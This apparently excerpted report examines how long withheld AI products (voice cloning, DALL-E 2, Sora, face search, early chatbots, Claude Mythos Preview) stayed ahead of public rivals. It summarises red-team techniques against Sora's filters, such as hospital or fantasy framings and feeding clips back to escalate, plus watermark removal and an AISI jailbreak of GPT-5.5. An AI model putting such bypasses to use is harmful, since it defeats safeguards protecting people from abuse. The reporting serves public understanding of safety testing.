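The restriction was still in force in late 2026. OpenAI requires a voice sample of up to 60 seconds and a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and the two voices must match. This consent check is the first of the protections OpenAI called for in 2024. OpenAI doesn't mention the second, a list of prominent voices the system will refuse to copy, in its instructions to developers. Someone might defeat the consent check by generating the sentence with another company's cloning tool, but they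 would then have little need for OpenAI's.

Since 16 October 2026, any customer of OpenAI's API has been able to create a new voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. OpenAI forbids customers from using this to imitate a named person. Copying a voice from a recording still requires approval.

On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down its oldest text-to-speech models, ending the preset voices it began selling in 2023. These models are probably the last public products to run on Voice Engine. Jason Snell, who used one of OpenAI's older voices for an audio newsletter, wrote in Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) that the change would also affect Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud and has many visually impaired users. Some of them have listened to the same voice for years. Snell tested several replacements for his newsletter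 and chose ElevenLabs.

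## Image and video generators: delays of months while rivals released theirs

OpenAI's picture generator, DALL-E 2, led publicly available rivals by three to five months. Its video generator, Sora, led by four months at most and possibly not at all. OpenAI kept restricting access to both models after the public could use a rival's.

### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture. Most people could only join a waiting list. OpenAI worried about sexual and violent images, harassment and false news, so it admitted small groups first and studied what they made. Its filters blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

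Google announced a similar model, Imagen, that May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Its researchers said that people might misuse the model. They also said it had learned partly from unfiltered web data containing pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, a problem that vetting users would not have solved.

Rivals soon released similar generators to the public. Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, opened its generator to everyone on 12 July. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. The model came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone with the weights could remove it. The licence banned various harmful uses, though Stability AI could do little to enforce it on private machines.

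DALL-E 2's lead was 97 days if Midjourney counts as an equivalent, and 138 days if only Stable Diffusion does. Four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI began letting users edit photographs of real faces, and on 28 September it dropped the waiting list. OpenAI credited safety systems it had improved using what it learned from early users, but competition would explain the timing just as well.

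Google waited much longer. It gave ordinary users a later version of Imagen in a free online tool in February 2024, more than 17 months after Stable Diffusion became available to download.

### Three video models that stayed in the laboratory

Meta showed Make-A-Video, which generated clips a few seconds long, on 29 September 2022. It said it wanted to make the technology public eventually but would first keep testing it to make each step of the release safe. Google followed on 5 October with Imagen Video. Its researchers could filter out much of the explicit and violent material but found social biases and stereotypes harder to detect. They decided to keep the model and code private until they had dealt with these concerns.

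The public got comparable, if cruder, tools in 2023. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published an open-weight video model in March. The American start-up Runway introduced its Gen-2 model the same month, as TechTarget notes, and opened it to the public in June. Make-A-Video's lead was between six and nine months, depending on how good a match has to be.

The stated reason for delay had changed by October 2024, when Meta announced Movie Gen. Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, wrote that it wouldn't become a product soon because it was still expensive and took too long to generate a video. In *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta claims better overall video quality than Sora and the models of two start-ups, Runway and Luma. OpenAI had not yet released Sora, so Meta had to compare its results with clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

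Movie Gen could also make a video of a particular person from a photograph, which Meta said no commercial system could yet do. This feature could be used for impersonation. Meta withheld the weights but described the design and training at length, hoping to speed up other people's research. Two months later the Chinese company Tencent released HunyuanVideo, a strong open-weight video generator.

### Sora: a preview, a protest and a partial release

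OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates video from written prompts, on 15 February 2024 but let very few people use it. Like Voice Engine, Sora starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *Creating video from text* presented sample clips and said the model could produce up to a minute of video. The clips included some failures, such as a basketball that explodes after passing through the hoop.

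The first outsiders to get access to Sora were red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, and some artists, designers and filmmakers. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024) said OpenAI had no plans for a broad release soon because it was still working on misinformation, hateful content, bias and labelling. Tim Brooks, one of Sora's research leads, said the team had no timeline for turning it into a product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released anytime soon*.

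On 26 November, some of the artists protested by publishing a way for anyone to use Sora through their own access to its API. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reports that they accused OpenAI of luring them into "art washing", or making the tool look good for artists. They said the company had to approve everything they produced with it and that the programme seemed to be mainly for publicity. More than 600 artists signed their open letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*.

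OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback. Quartz reported that it cut off access for all the artists about three hours after the leak. The company could do this because the protesters had shared only access to a model on its servers. Goldman points out that the damage to OpenAI would have been far greater if they had published the weights.

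The public release came on 9 December, 298 days after the preview. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced a faster version, Sora Turbo, for adults with a paid ChatGPT subscription. The release excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and the announcement gave no reason. Subscribers there waited until the end of February 2025, almost twelve weeks longer than other subscribers.

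### What the public could use in the meantime

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, launched the first serious rival, Kling, on 6 June 2024. Yang (2024), who tried it through Kuaishou's app, called it the first text-to-video model that the public could test freely. At first users needed a Chinese mobile number. From 24 July they needed only an email address (The Decoder, *Impressive KLING AI video generator now available internationally*, 2024). Luma had opened its Dream Machine to everyone on 12 June.

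| Date in 2024 | System | Who could use it | Days after Sora's preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Kling | People with a Chinese mobile number | 112 |
| 12 June | Luma's Dream Machine | Anyone, with a free version | 118 |
| 1 July | Runway's Gen-3 Alpha | Paying customers | 137 |
| 24 July | Kling 1.0 | Anyone with an email address | 160 |
| 27 August | CogVideoX-5B | Anyone, by download | 194 |
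| 22 October | Mochi 1 | Anyone, by download | 250 |
| 3 December | HunyuanVideo | By download, but its licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | 292 |
| 9 December | Sora | Paying adults outside most of Europe | 298 |

Sora's lead lasted 118 days, from its preview to the launch of Dream Machine. For the remaining 180 days of the delay, OpenAI withheld a kind of tool that people could get elsewhere. The first downloadable model of similar ambition took about six months to appear.

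These figures depend on counting Dream Machine as a match for what OpenAI had shown, but in June it was weaker. Its clips lasted about five seconds, compared with ten for Gen-3. The worldwide version of Kling was also limited to five seconds, and KrASIA's *Kuaishou's Kling AI video generator launches globally to challenge OpenAI's Sora* describes a clip of a puppy driving a car from the wrong side of the steering wheel. The technology writer Tarantola found that Kling could take 15 minutes or more to make five seconds of video.

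But OpenAI chose which clips to show in February, and nobody outside could check how typical they were. The fairer comparison is with the version of Sora eventually sold to the public, which made clips of up to 20 seconds. Its early reviews were poor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora doesn’t feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* describes a gymnast whose arms, legs and head changed places as she tumbled, and calls many rivals' clips better and faster. However, Ethan Mollick, who researches AI, thought the clips from the November leak looked far better than those from competing tools, though according to Marketing AI Institute he cautioned that they might not be representative.

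No one seems to have run a thorough public comparison while Sora was closed, since outsiders couldn't run their own prompts on it. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) tested Kling, Gen-3, Dream Machine and other services that autumn, along with three open-weight models, mostly on clips of four to ten seconds. By then, people had a wide choice of tools for short videos. None of the early tools clearly matched the minute-long scenes in OpenAI's preview, but the version of Sora released in December didn't offer scenes that long either.

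Length also matters less for some misuses than for others. A false news clip can mislead viewers in five seconds, although a filmmaker may need a minute of consistent action. The summer's tools were therefore a closer match in their potential to produce misleading footage than their technical shortcomings suggest.

### Safety was one of several reasons for the wait

In March 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave that year's elections as one of two reasons for holding Sora back. Hetzner (2024), in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, quotes her saying that OpenAI would release nothing it didn't "feel confident on" when it came to effects on elections. OpenAI released Sora 34 days after the American presidential vote, which is consistent with that promise. But voters could see videos from Kling, Luma and Runway throughout the last months of the campaign,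 so OpenAI's delay couldn't keep realistic AI video out of the campaign.

Her other reason was that Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than OpenAI's image generator, and the company had only begun to look for savings. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Digital Trends cites a report by The Information that early versions took up to ten minutes to produce a one-minute clip. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, blamed the delay on the need to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and find enough computing power. Sam Altman said in the same online discussion that OpenAI couldn't ship as many things at once as it wanted, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*.

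The launch supported the argument that cost had delayed Sora. OpenAI stopped accepting new Sora accounts within hours. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora* attributes this to high demand and says sign-ups were open again by 16 December. OpenAI still couldn't serve everyone after ten months of work and with a much faster model, so it could hardly have done so in February.

Quality also held Sora back. Brooks said in early 2024 that the model rendered hands and complex movement poorly, and that it was still unclear how to improve it. OpenAI admitted at launch that Sora often got physics wrong.

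Copyright is the least supported explanation for the delay. Murati wouldn't give details of Sora's training data and told her interviewer she wasn't sure whether it included YouTube videos. Several authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over training data at the time. OpenAI had good reason to worry about copyright, but there is no sign that this changed the release date.

OpenAI had more than one reason for holding Sora back, which affects the estimate of its lead time. If Sora was too slow and costly to offer before June 2024, rivals' generators were already open to the public when OpenAI could first have released it, and its lead time was zero. The figure of 118 days is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that OpenAI could have sold the February model as it stood, perhaps at a high price to a few customers.

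### Tests, filters and marks

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) is the main record of what the company did before the release. Testers tried a version without safeguards in early 2024. From September to December, red teamers in nine countries tested the product itself and examined more than 15,000 generated items. Over nine months, OpenAI studied more than 500,000 requests from over 300 early users.

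The red teamers found faults that OpenAI might otherwise have discovered only after launch. Setting a request in a hospital or a fantasy world made the filters against sexual content less effective, until OpenAI added protections. Some testers got material that a single request couldn't produce by generating many harmless-looking clips, picking the most worrying one and feeding it back to Sora as the starting point for something worse.

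OpenAI ended up with several layers of filters. One checked the written request, others examined uploaded pictures and the finished video, and a customised version of GPT looked for particular problems such as deceptive content. OpenAI measured some of them:

- **Nudity and suggestive content.** Filters on the request stopped 97.25 percent of roughly 200 forbidden examples. Checking the finished videos as well raised this only to 97.59 percent.
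- **Deceptive election content.** The filter caught 98.23 percent of the forbidden examples in a set of about 500. About one in nine of the items it flagged was innocent.
- **Images of children.** The detector recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children. It also wrongly flagged 366 other images, most of them drawings or cartoons of children.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and used synthetic examples for the election filter. People who want to get round a filter keep changing their wording, as the red teamers did, so the filters' success rate against them would probably be lower.

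OpenAI also attached C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to Sora's videos and added a moving visible watermark by default. It built an internal search tool for tracing videos back to Sora. Because artists had complained that the watermark spoiled their work, OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. Those videos lacked the only sign of their origin that an ordinary viewer would notice.

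The strictest limits concerned real people. Only a small group of testers could upload pictures of a person, and nobody could upload pictures of minors. OpenAI rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, and did something similar with requests for a living artist's style.

WITNESS, an organisation that works on video and human rights, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora is here* that it had not been invited to join the red teaming. It argued that OpenAI had concentrated on forbidden content and paid less attention to videos that mislead through style or context. Shaky handheld footage, for example, looks as if a bystander filmed it on a phone. OpenAI had acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that a generated protest scene is harmless in a film but deceptive when someone posts it as news.

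### How the limits held up in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, with sound and a social media app, on 30 September 2025, this time without holding the model back for months after showing it. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company limited invitations at first, blocked all video uploads and restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people. Users who wanted to appear in videos could record themselves and decide who might use their likeness, which OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* calls a consent-based arrangement. Every video had a visible watermark at launch.

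The watermark was a reliable sign for about a week. 404 Media reported that programs to remove it were widespread by 7 October. The metadata and OpenAI's internal tracing tools could still identify some videos, but neither is visible to someone scrolling through a feed.

The consent rule also didn't cover the dead, who can't give or refuse permission. Families objected when users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and others. OpenAI had spent much of 2024 on the problem of likeness, but it added protections for the dead only after these complaints, when it blocked videos of King and let the representatives of other dead public figures opt out.

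NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Sora 2 that October with 20 false claims. The model produced convincing videos for 16 of them, including one of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. The result supports WITNESS's objection that a filter for forbidden content will let through many plausible falsehoods. It doesn't directly contradict the 98 percent in OpenAI's earlier test, because the model and prompts were different and 20 claims is a small sample.

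OpenAI also had to revise its approach to copyright within days. Sora 2 at first allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners more control, closer to the opt-in rule for people's faces. He said his staff had discussed the issue at length before launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". This is an argument against long previews, and also an admission that the experiment involved other people's characters and likenesses.

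OpenAI later loosened one of its original limits. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly and kept the watermark when users shared them. But an attestation is only the user's word, and Consumer Reports had criticised the same weak check in voice-cloning products.

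### Deepfakes made with other companies' models

Much of the evidence of the worst harm in 2025 and 2026 concerns tools that OpenAI didn't control. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. The charity had already reported that offenders were training freely available models further on real abuse material.

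Good video models started to become downloadable in the second half of 2024, and that is the important date for this kind of harm. Even if OpenAI filtered every request on its own servers, it would have no effect on someone running an altered model at home. Keeping Sora's weights private did at least avoid adding another strong model to the ones people could download.

Hosted services can be just as harmful if their safeguards are poor. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. In February the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, and users quickly spread realistic clips of famous actors made with it, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

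Sora's filters and its limits on real people probably prevented some casual abuse on OpenAI's service. Nobody has measured how much, or how many of the users Sora turned away went to a competitor. There is less reason to think the ten-month delay before the first release reduced harm, because most of the recorded abuse happened later and much of it involved other models.

### Sora's closure in 2026

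On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. AP (2026) noted that the app had gone viral the previous autumn and raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, but the closure seems to have had other causes. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* relays a Wall Street Journal account that the company needed the capacity for its coding and business tools, and that neither the bills nor the copyright claims led to the closure.

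The Sora app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and a billion-dollar deal with Disney. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted part of Field's article and highlighted complaints from civil society groups that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress.

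OpenAI's closure of Sora removed one supplier from a crowded market. By then, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from ByteDance, Runway and Kuaishou above Sora 2. ByteDance released another version of its Seedance model in July, two months before OpenAI switched off the last of Sora.

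## Chatbots and face search: held back until another company released them

A company that holds back a risky product may leave the first release to a less careful company. This happened with face search, which uses a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of them online. Google and Facebook both developed the technology and declined to offer it to the public, and start-ups later sold it. Similarly, Google and Anthropic each had an unreleased chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

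### The face search that Google and Facebook didn't offer

By 2010 Google's photo program, Picasa, could suggest which of a user's own pictures showed the same person. Google left this ability out of Goggles, a phone app that searched the web using a picture, after privacy campaigners warned that stalkers could use it to identify strangers. According to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was responding to complaints about how the company had handled privacy in earlier launches. Fierce Network reported that he didn't rule out a later release.

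Google also had a business reason to hurry. *Google debates face recognition technology* (2010) reports that the company feared losing an important advantage to rivals such as Face.com, an Israeli start-up. In March 2011, a Google engineer told CNN that face recognition would come out once the company had "acceptable privacy models in place" (*Google making app that would identify peoples faces*). Google then denied any such plan and told Search Engine Land that it would put face recognition in a mobile app only with very strict privacy controls.

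Schmidt, by then executive chairman, was blunter at a conference on 31 May 2011. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," he said, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which doubted his account. He later told a Minnesota audience that the system could identify the people in a picture of a room. He said it had a 50 percent chance of recognising someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, the Star Tribune reported. By those figures, the withheld system was much less reliable than the products that followed it.

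Schmidt worried about what a dictator might do with face search. He also feared, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), that making it popular would lead governments to pass sweeping laws with unintended effects. Concern for the public and concern for Google's business both favoured waiting, so it is hard to separate them here. In December 2011 Google released a narrower feature, Find My Face, which suggested names for people in photographs only if they had opted in. Boulton (2011), in *Google's Opt-In Facial Recognition Avoids Facebook's Missteps*, reports that analysts and security researchers praised how this differed from Facebook's approach.

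In 2015 and 2016, Facebook developed an app that let employees identify people by pointing a phone at them, according to Business Insider. The company told VentureBeat (2019) that the app recognised only employees and any of their friends who had turned on face recognition. It described the app as a way to learn about new technology, which doesn't show that Facebook held back a finished product out of caution.

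In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, went further and shut down the face recognition that suggested tags in users' photographs. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and Meta deleted over a billion templates, the numerical descriptions of users' faces. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. He admitted that blind users would no longer hear the names of friends in pictures. Meta had also faced a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, as The Record notes, and had settled it for $650 million. EFF thinks Meta stopped only because of such legal and financial consequences.

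### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, got a tip in November 2019 that an obscure company called Clearview AI could identify almost anyone from one photograph. She published her findings in January 2020. Clearview had copied pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites without asking the people in them, and it let customers search the collection by face. Hill told EFF that the collection held 3 billion faces at that point and 30 billion by the time of their interview.

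Hill first assumed that Clearview had made a technical advance. She changed her mind when she learned that Facebook and Google had developed the same ability earlier, as she explains in WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*. She told Harvard Gazette (2023) that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one".

Clearview sells mainly to the police. By early 2020 more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had begun using it, according to company figures that Tim Hornyak cites in a review of Hill's book. Ordinary people can use PimEyes, a website that two Polish programmers founded in 2017. *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) describes how a user uploads a face and gets back matching pictures from across the web, including some that the person pictured has never seen. PimEyes doesn't supply names, but the pages where the pictures appear often include them.

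PimEyes's rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who has agreed, but nothing enforces this. Its chief executive told Allyn that critics overstated the abuse and that the site had caught only a few hundred cases, such as stalking or searches for children. That figure leaves out any abuse the site missed. The company had also blocked access from 27 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, because it feared governments would use the site to find protesters.

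The arrest of Randal Quran Reid is evidence against Clearview. Police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a sheriff's office there relied on a Clearview match. He spent nearly a week in jail. Writers often illustrate the danger with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 and held for nearly 30 hours after a false face match, but his case isn't evidence against Clearview because the police had used another company's software to search official photographs.

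Regulators responded mostly after Clearview had built its database. Italy's privacy authority fined the company €20 million in March 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. In a 2022 Illinois court settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. It kept its police customers and continued to grow. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* quotes its claim to have more than 40 billion images.

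Allyn reported in 2023 that analysts expected the largest technology companies to eventually give in and offer face search. Meta came close in 2026. As early as January, its engineers had put code for NameTag into the companion app for its smart glasses. Once switched on, the feature would tell the wearer who was in front of them. More than 70 advocacy groups objected in April, and a Meta spokesperson replied, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product, we do not," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

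WIRED reported in June that facial recognition code in Meta's smart glasses app was already on millions of phones, and Meta removed it within two days. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied any connection between the removal and WIRED's report. According to *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*, an internal memo had reportedly proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be distracted. If the memo is genuine, some people at Meta thought the remaining obstacle to launching was bad publicity, no longer the danger to strangers.

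### LaMDA and the first Claude

Google announced LaMDA, a model trained for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. The company warned that such models can absorb biases, repeat hateful speech and spread misleading information. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations, one of which kept the conversation on dogs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The following month Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers could hurt Google's reputation more than a small start-up's. Google nevertheless opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, initially running it on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google had probably not solved the problem of wrong answers in those four months, but it had decided that it could no longer wait.

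Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025) that the company "messed up" after publishing its 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2. He said it invested too little in computing power and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He was speaking of chatbots generally and didn't name LaMDA. His account blames neglect as well as caution, and neglect would have left Google with less to release. The fear he describes is closer to embarrassment than to concern about harm. By February 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing Google as getting back to a "shipping culture".

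Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held Claude back because a release might set off an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out.

In 2024 Amodei was unsure whether waiting had been right. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. "But it's not totally clear-cut." TIME observed that a race began anyway and that waiting had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. He sounded more confident on a podcast in February 2026, where he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably "ceded the lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV.

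Amodei has an interest in this story, which presents his company as willing to make sacrifices for its principles. But Anthropic did give something up, and it is hard to find a commercial motive for letting a rival release first. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic wasn't yet organised to sell anything. Amodei told Fortune that when the company began, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". If so, the sacrifice would have felt smaller in 2022 than it looks now, though the stated reason could still be true.

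Whether the world gained those months depends on what prompted OpenAI to release ChatGPT. Some commentators suspect that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude and hurried their own chatbot out. If they did, Claude helped start the race even though it hadn't been released. Few people outside the industry could have used the time to prepare, because they didn't know such a capable chatbot existed.

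### Should the careful developer go first?

Some people conclude from cases like these that the most careful developer should release first. Their argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will release the capability anyway.
2. The first release sets the norms that later releases follow.
3. A careful developer would set better norms than a careless one.

Schmidt agreed that the release of face search was inevitable but still held it back. "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he said in May 2011, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). He was right, but it took years. Tech.co's *Mass Facial Recognition Is Horrifying and in Your Future* describes a Russian app that in 2016 found people on the social network VK from a photograph, which may have been the first public equivalent. The waits were much shorter for chatbots.

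| Held-back system | In existence by | First public match | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face search | May 2011 | Russian app for one network, 2016; PimEyes for the wider web, from 2017 | 5 to 6 years |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | Character.AI, September 2022 | 16 months |
| Claude | About August 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 months |

Holding back a model doesn't stop the staff who know how to build another from leaving. LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google and matched it at their own company, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Brin also pointed out that OpenAI had hired some of Google's people.

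Google's restraint was not the only reason face search was delayed by five or six years. Recognition software improved greatly over that period, and Schmidt's system missed half the people it should have recognised. But in 2011 very few companies had both good software and an index of the world's pictures, so a decision by Google mattered more then than it would have in 2017. Facebook also removed one likely competitor by buying Face.com in 2012 and closing its service to outside programmers. The delay let most people walk past a stranger with a camera and remain anonymous for those years, which was a large benefit even if it could not last.

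Governments and the public did little to prepare in the meantime. The United States still had no federal law on face recognition in 2023, and people kept posting the photographs that Clearview would collect. An early release by Google might have provoked the sweeping laws that Schmidt feared, some of which privacy campaigners would have welcomed.

The evidence that a first release sets norms is mixed. ChatGPT set the norm of releasing chatbots quickly and free to everyone, and Google followed within months. By contrast, regulators punished Clearview, and Meta closed its own, much milder system the year after Hill's exposé. Google had taken a careful first step in 2011 with an opt-in tagging feature, but this did not stop Clearview from ignoring consent altogether. A good example restrains companies that care about their reputation, and start-ups such as Clearview had very little reputation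 to lose.

A careful developer might still have offered something better. Meta's spokesperson promised "a very thoughtful approach" if the company ever released face recognition for its glasses. Google could have built a search that first checked that the face belonged to the user, a rule PimEyes states but doesn't enforce. That would have helped people find pictures of themselves and might have taken some of PimEyes's customers. It wouldn't have been useful to police or stalkers, who want to identify people without their consent. Clearview would have had the same market, and probably more investors once Google had shown that face search worked.

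The main objection to going first is that a release can spur rivals, as publicity about GPT-3 did. ChatGPT's reception, which TIME calls a frenzy of hype and investment, is strong evidence for this objection. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei compares his choice to the game in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. He complained that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones.

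For Claude, though, the objection and the case for going first are both weak. If ChatGPT was coming in November regardless, an earlier release by Anthropic would have started the race at most about three months sooner. Anthropic might have gained more customers, money and influence over what people expected of a chatbot, but nobody can say whether it would have used that influence well. It would have faced the same pressure to release the next model quickly, and perhaps more, because it would have had a lead to defend.

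The argument also requires somebody to decide which developer is the careful one. OpenAI had the best-known record of restraint in 2022, having held back GPT-2 while other laboratories followed its lead, yet it started the chatbot race. Most laboratories believe they are more responsible than their rivals, so if each accepts that the responsible one should release first, they will all hurry to release.

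## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model and the models that matched it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's ability to write code and reason about it.

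Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would be less careful. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had released their leading closed models.

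Anthropic also named a condition for wider release, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2 in February 2019. The condition was safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less capable model. But Anthropic set no date and did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

### The evidence for the warning

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated testing tools had run the line containing a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux,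 which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Developers had fixed all of these before Anthropic described them. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April.

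DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. CyberGym describes known flaws to a model and asks it to make the affected program crash. Mythos Preview could also turn 72.4 percent of the flaws it identified into working exploits, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the model on its own software and judged it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw.

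### GPT-5.5 within a month

Before the end of April, OpenAI had made a rival model, GPT-5.5, publicly available in ChatGPT and its API. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, completed 52.4 percent.

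AISI also tested both models on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. Neither could complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results mostly apply to poorly protected targets.

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution, or that critics were right to suspect a shortage of computing power. A shortage is possible, as OpenAI's experience with Sora shows, but it would not rule out a sincere worry about misuse.

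GPT-5.5 arrived too soon for OpenAI to have copied Mythos Preview. A model of this size takes months to develop, so OpenAI must have been close to finishing when Anthropic announced its own. The publicity that seems to have hurried other groups into matching GPT-3 therefore can't explain this match. AISI thought that both models had become better at hacking because they had become better at coding, reasoning and working independently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one model family. On that view, any laboratory that built a good enough general model was likely to reach similar hacking ability.

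AISI's April comparison understated what Anthropic was holding back. In May, the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved later in development). ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had completed only the company network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given its partners the stronger version on 7 April. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched an early version that the partners weren't using.

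GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't simply ask it to attack a company. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a single jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions) that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them to try. Needing that much expert work would stop most casual users but very few professional criminals. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked.

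### How OpenAI restricted its own models

OpenAI also limited access to its strongest hacking tools. It offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in June made it more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on key tests. By August, both companies required organisations to register before using their models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

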